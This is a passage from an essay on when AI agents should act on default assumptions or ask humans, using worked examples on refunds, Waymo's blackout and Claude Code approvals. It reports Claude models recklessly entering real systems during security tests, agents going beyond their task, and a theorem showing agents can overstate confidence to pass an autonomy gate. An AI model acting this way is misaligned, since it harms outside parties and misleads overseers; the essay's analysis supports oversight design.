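An agent that doesn't lack information, as the agents above did, can still fail by holding on to a belief that seems to settle the matter when the situation no longer fits it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

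The models' assumption that the security tests were simulations resembles a default prior in that it would usually be right, since most such tests presumably are simulations, and the models applied it to the rare cases where it was wrong. But the assumption came from something specific that the people in charge had told them about the present case, not from averaging over past cases, and an agent should normally believe such statements.

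An agent should still revise its default assumptions when it sees new evidence. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 tests described as simulations really are simulations, and the agent then sees something 100 times as likely on a real system as on a simulated one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the system is real rises from 0.1% to about 9%. If attacking a real system would do 1,000 units of harm and stopping to ask would do 5, the expected harm of continuing rises from 1 to about 91. Continuing would now be reckless, even though it was reasonable before the evidence appeared and the system is still probably simulated.

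So an assumption that overrides evidence explains only part of the behaviour. A model could update its beliefs perfectly and still do harm by acting on the more likely possibility without weighing what happens if the other one is true. The word "recklessly" in Anthropic's assessment fits this fault at least as well as it fits letting an assumption override evidence.

A model might also have reason to give the evidence little weight. Good simulations look real, so a convincing website or a working login page may be almost as likely inside a simulation as outside one. If the sign in the example were only twice as likely on a real system, the chance that the system was real would rise to just 0.2%. Closer inspection might then not show whether the system is real, but asking whoever had set up the network could. An agent that asks only when none of its beliefs applies would not ask in this case,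 because it has a belief that applies, even though that belief is wrong. It would need a further rule, such as asking whenever an observation conflicts with what it has been told and its next step could harm someone if the observation is correct.

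## What happens when help is slow, wrong or overloaded?

Even if an agent asks at the right moment, somebody has to read the question, know the answer and reply in time. The agent also needs something harmless to do while it waits.

### When every agent asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may also ask a remote worker to confirm its choice. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests. The backlog delayed responses, which added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

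By Waymo's account, requests for confirmation contributed to the stoppages, although it blames the gridlock mainly on the scale of the outage and the number of dead signals. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, and more than 60 cars that people had to move manually. Some of the stopped cars were presumably stuck in traffic, not waiting for an answer.

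The Voice of San Francisco reports that a Waymo director told city legislators the cars had coped with the early stages of the blackout, but by evening their requests for help were overloading the remote staff. The overload also affected the hotline for emergency services. Dispatchers called it 31 times, and in at least one case emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told the state regulator stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances".

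Suppose remote staff can answer 100 questions an hour and normally receive 60. If an outage raises that to 300, a queue builds up at 200 questions an hour. After two hours, a new question has 400 others ahead of it and waits four hours. A company that staffs for the normal rate assumes that its agents will run into trouble at different times, but an outage gives them all the same problem at once.

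Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent software failure in the cars. Stopping to request confirmation at a dark junction is reasonable caution for a single car. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. Its updates give the cars information about regional outages so they can proceed more decisively. One piece of information can replace thousands of nearly identical requests, but if it is wrong, every car makes the same mistake.

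### Choosing what to do while waiting

A "minimal risk condition" is the engineering term for the state a self-driving car should reach when it can't continue its trip. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that the definition needs a minimum standard, citing cars that stopped in junctions and active traffic lanes. Stopping may protect a car's passengers but block a fire engine, and hundreds of stopped cars do much more harm than one.

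The refund agent has a safer way to wait, because it can hold a payment. Suppose the manager is always right but has time for only 40 of the 100 unfamiliar requests. Those 40 answers cost 200. Of the other 60 requests, 36 are legitimate and 24 are not. If holding a request costs 10 in total, including the eventual answer, the agent's options are:

| Treatment of the other 60 requests | Cost of those 60 | Total cost |
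|---|---|---|
| Hold them | 600 | 800 |
| Refuse them | 720 | 920 |
| Approve them | 960 | 1,160 |

Refusing a request costs 12 on average, so holding it is best only if that costs less. If the eventual answer costs 5 and each day of waiting costs 2, the shop could hold a request for up to three full days before refusing became cheaper. If holding a request cost 15, the total would rise to 1,100, and the agent should refuse the 60 requests instead.

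An agent that still trusted its 90% default would instead approve all 60 requests, expecting to lose 4 on each, or 240 in total, but actually losing 960. So when answers are in short supply, an agent can still make the mistake that asking was supposed to prevent.

The agent can avoid this by using the 40 answers before it decides about the rest. If 24 of the 40 were legitimate, and the agent treats its 90% default as worth ten past cases, it now estimates that each remaining request has a (24 + 9)/(40 + 10), or 66%, chance of being legitimate. The expected loss is then 13.6 for approving a request and 13.2 for refusing it, so the agent holds the requests at a loss of 10 each. This works only if the 40 are typical of the 100. If the manager picked the most suspicious ones, they would be a poor guide to the rest.

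### Approval without reading

A quick reply doesn't help if the person hasn't read the question. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default before it ran commands or changed files. Users approved 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone is weak evidence of approval fatigue, because most of the commands were probably harmless.

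Anthropic commissioned a test with 1,053 paid testers in which one approval prompt partway through each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it only 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main cause, because even fresh testers missed about five in six. The testers weren't working on their own code, which probably made them less careful.

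An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic has since made it the default for most subscribers. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the classifier blocks harmless ones. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user, so users, who missed most of the dangerous commands, still handle some of the most doubtful cases.

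People do examine some questions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented but only 3% of its requests for permission, perhaps because a plan is easier to judge than a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that missing or uninformative user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some cases involved both). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. The refund agent should tell the manager that it proposes refunding a ticket to a moved concert and has no similar case on record, instead of asking her to approve a request number.

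Fewer prompts don't guarantee closer attention either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the task required, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. People who decided on every action approved these seven 40% of the time. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67% of the unnecessary actions they were asked about.

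Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since the study took about 11 minutes. The 67% also leaves out actions that people had already blocked with "never", and an unrequested action isn't always unwelcome. For example, everyone in the second group who saw a request to phone the airport and confirm the flight approved it. Most rules didn't settle the decision beforehand, because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140.

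Asking can be worse than acting on the default if the person asked is inattentive. Suppose the manager approves every legitimate refund request but catches only 13.6% of the illegitimate ones. Asking her about all 100 unfamiliar requests costs 500, and about 35 illegitimate ones still get through, costing another 1,380. The total is about 1,880, compared with 1,600 for approving everything without asking. She would have to catch at least 31% of the illegitimate requests for asking to be better than approving everything, and at least 56% for it to be better than refusing everything.

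### When the agent gains by not asking

A shop could save its manager's attention by letting the agent act alone whenever its stated confidence is high enough. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, show how such a confidence gate can distort the confidence it relies on. Their theorem says that an agent can't always choose the most useful action, always report its true chance of success, and always act without help. It can achieve any two of these fully, given a strict threshold and a safer alternative on every task. The result has three main premises:

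- The supervisor lets the agent act alone only if its reported confidence reaches a threshold.
- On some tasks, the most useful action has a chance of success below the threshold.
- The agent knows this chance, but the supervisor doesn't.

When the most useful action on a task falls below the confidence threshold, an agent that chooses it and reports its confidence honestly has to ask for help. It can act alone only by overstating its confidence or choosing a safer, less useful action.

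The theorem follows almost directly from its premises, but the paper also calculates when a reward for acting alone makes overstatement worthwhile. Let *p* be the true chance of success and *r* the reported one. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on *r*, the agent's expected reward is

$$V(r)=-w_C\,(r-p)^2+w_A\,R\,q(r).$$

The first term is the Brier penalty for inaccurate confidence, with weight *w<sub>C</sub>*. In the second, *w<sub>A</sub>* is the weight on acting alone, *R* is the value of the task, and *q*(*r*) is 1 if the report passes the gate and 0 otherwise. If the threshold is *r*<sub>min</sub>, overstating pays when

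$$w_A R > w_C\,(r_{\min}-p)^2.$$

Suppose the threshold is 87.5% and the refund agent correctly estimates that an approval has a 60% chance of being right. With *w<sub>C</sub>* = 1, the agent gains by reporting 87.5% if the reward for acting alone is above 0.076. If the true chance is 85%, a reward of 0.0007 is enough. Small overstatements are also the hardest to detect, because the number of outcomes a supervisor needs scales with the inverse square of the overstatement. Detecting one of 2.5 percentage points takes on the order of 1,600 outcomes.

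The supervisor can respond by raising the threshold. If the reward for acting alone is 0.01, a threshold of 97.5% lets the right cases through, although many of the reported confidence levels are false. An agent with a true chance between 87.5% and 97.5% gains by overstating its confidence to reach the threshold, but one below 87.5% doesn't. Once the reward exceeds about 0.016, even a threshold of 100% lets some wrong cases through.

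The theorem requires honest confidence on each task. If confidence only has to be calibrated on average, an agent can act like a default prior, reporting its overall success rate every time and never asking for help as long as that rate is above the threshold. The refund agent's 90% exceeds the 87.5% threshold for the concert ticket, even with no reward for acting alone and no deliberate exaggeration.

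Lovén and colleagues tested the incentive with 540 combinations of settings and a small language model, Qwen-2.5-7B. In the main comparison, the model gave 32 answers to each of 100 tasks, and a formula chose the one that scored best on accurate confidence and passing the gate combined. With the largest bonus for passing, the Brier score was 41% worse than with no bonus. On tasks the model usually got wrong or couldn't solve reliably enough, 66% of the chosen answers had confidence between 0.7, the threshold for passing, and 0.8, compared with 19% when there was only one answer. Because the researchers put the bonus into the selection formula, the experiment confirms the calculation but doesn't show that a trained model would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

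Two proposed solutions both give up full autonomy. In the first, the agent passes tasks below the confidence threshold to a competent delegate, and an outside mechanism enforces honest reports. This requires a delegate with time to help, and there may be none during an overload. In the second, a separate critic that gets no reward for autonomy reports the confidence instead of the agent. The critic must know the agent's true chance of success, and in an unfamiliar situation perhaps nobody does.

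An agent whose goals conflict with its designers' would have a further reason not to ask. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty, but replies that asking for help is intended as part of the training meant to align agents, not as a way to catch misaligned ones after release. If designers make the agent uncertain about its true objective, it has a reason to ask, because it can learn more about that objective from the answers. This is a fair answer, but it relies on training to preserve the uncertainty. An agent that has become certain of the wrong objective has no reason to ask, and a training reward for finishing without help would undermine the approach.

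### Combining the default with a request for help

An agent doesn't have to treat every unfamiliar situation in the same way. A designer could give it these rules:

1. If a specific learned belief matches the situation, act on it.
2. If none matches and a mistake would be cheap and easy to reverse, back off to a wider class and label the result as a default.
3. Otherwise, take a safe fallback action and ask.

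For the concert customer, the agent could use its experience with other event tickets to guess which department should handle the request, since a colleague can easily redirect it. But it should hold the payment and ask, because the shop might never recover the money. Asking only when a mistake would be hard to undo also leaves the manager more time for questions that matter.

*Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra, 2026) uses the value of information to choose between a default assumption and a question. When the manager is overloaded, asking costs more than her fee. In the example with 40 answers, each question costs 10 instead of 5 because asking about one request makes another wait.

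The first rule can fail too, because a stored belief may be out of date. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* that whether to check a memory depends on how the agent will use it. An agent might send routine documents to an address it stored sixty days ago without checking it first, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable.

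Suppose there is a 10% chance that the address is wrong. Not sending the parcel costs 20, and a check costs 2 and gives the right result 90% of the time. The agent should send the parcel without checking if a wrong delivery would cost less than about 62, and check first if it would cost between 62 and 1,440. Above 1,440, it should decline without checking, because even a confirmed address has a 1.2% chance of being wrong, and the possible loss is then too large to justify paying for the check.

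Wang and colleagues built this reasoning into a system called AMV-Guard. It identifies the facts that an action depends on, estimates the chance that each is wrong, and pays for a check only if the result could change its decision. They tested it on 640 cases in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for agents that use software tools, with three repetitions:

| Policy | Average cost of checks | Actions allowed | Harm rate | Task success |
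|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 0 | 100% | 68.8% | 68.2% |
| Check everything | 1.98 | 62.7% | 28.0% | 74.6% |
| Fixed policy with the same information | 1.84 | 38.8% | 6.8% | 72.3% |
| AMV-Guard | 1.22 | 44.2% | 7.0% | 73.9% |

AMV-Guard used about a third fewer resources on checks than the fixed policy, with similar harm and slightly more success. Checking everything resulted in a much higher harm rate, probably because some facts had no available check and some checks were unreliable. AMV-Guard and the fixed policy had low harm rates but were very cautious, allowing fewer than half of the proposed actions. In a second environment, AppWorld, a simpler version of AMV-Guard reduced the resources used on checks by 21.3%, but task success fell slightly.

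Another layered rule deals with conflicts between what a model has just read and what it learned in training. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Trust Context*, found that when models had little or no knowledge of a fact, they repeated a false passage more than 70% of the time, even if the error was blatant. Their remedy starts with a debate. One copy of the model defends the passage, another argues against it without having seen it, and a third judges whether the passage is reasonable. The system then chooses an answer as follows:

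1. If the judge accepts the passage, use its answer.
2. If not, and the model is at least 90% confident in its own answer, use that.
3. Otherwise, abstain.

Zhou and colleagues call the model's own answer its "prior", but it is a learned belief about the particular question. Their rule has no step for a default prior. The table shows the share of right answers for the five models they tested, with equal weight on correct and false passages:

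| Model | Correct passage | False passage | Overall | Best other method, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 95.7% | 29.7% | 62.7% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 54.5% | 74.6% | 70.8% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 95.3% | 49.9% | 72.6% | 64.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 91.0% | 47.9% | 69.8% | 72.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.0% | 28.4% | 61.7% | 61.0% |

The rule did best for four of the five models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did better with an ordinary debate, in which several copies of the model propose answers and discuss them. The models are now old. The scoring also gives no credit for abstaining, so these results don't show whether the system abstained at the right times.

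### Turning answers into beliefs

The agent can reduce its future need for help by learning from each answer. Suppose it starts with the 90% default for concert requests and treats it as worth ten cases, nine of them legitimate. The manager then answers 20 questions. If she finds 12 requests legitimate, the new estimate is

$$\frac{12+9}{20+10}=0.70,$$

which is below the 87.5% needed for approval, so the agent keeps asking. If she finds 19 legitimate, the estimate is 28/30, or 93%, and the agent can start approving such requests itself.

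But an inattentive manager could produce the second record from the first set of requests. If 12 of the 20 are legitimate and she catches only 13.6% of the other eight, she approves about 19. The agent would conclude that it no longer needs to ask, even though 40% of the requests are illegitimate. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

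The agent should weight each answer by how reliable its source is. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) tested a memory that stores a probability for each possible value of a fact and updates it by Bayes' rule. On part of a benchmark of ordinary conversations, this memory did no better than keeping the latest statement. On a test with contradictory and outdated statements, where it also estimated how reliable each observation was, it scored 100. Keeping the latest statement scored 67, and a language model that read the raw records scored 90.

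The memory first rated reliability from wording alone, so a false statement in confident language received a reliability of 0.96. Singh's solution is to rate the source as well and use the lower rating. The inattentive manager's approval should carry very little weight. If a request has a 60% chance of being legitimate, her approval raises that to only 63%.

The shop can measure the manager's attention as Anthropic did, by occasionally inserting a request it knows is illegitimate. After the agent starts approving requests itself, it should still send her a few at random. If only 80% of concert requests were legitimate, even a perfectly attentive manager would approve at least 19 out of 20 about 7% of the time. An agent that stopped asking after such a run could not discover the error.
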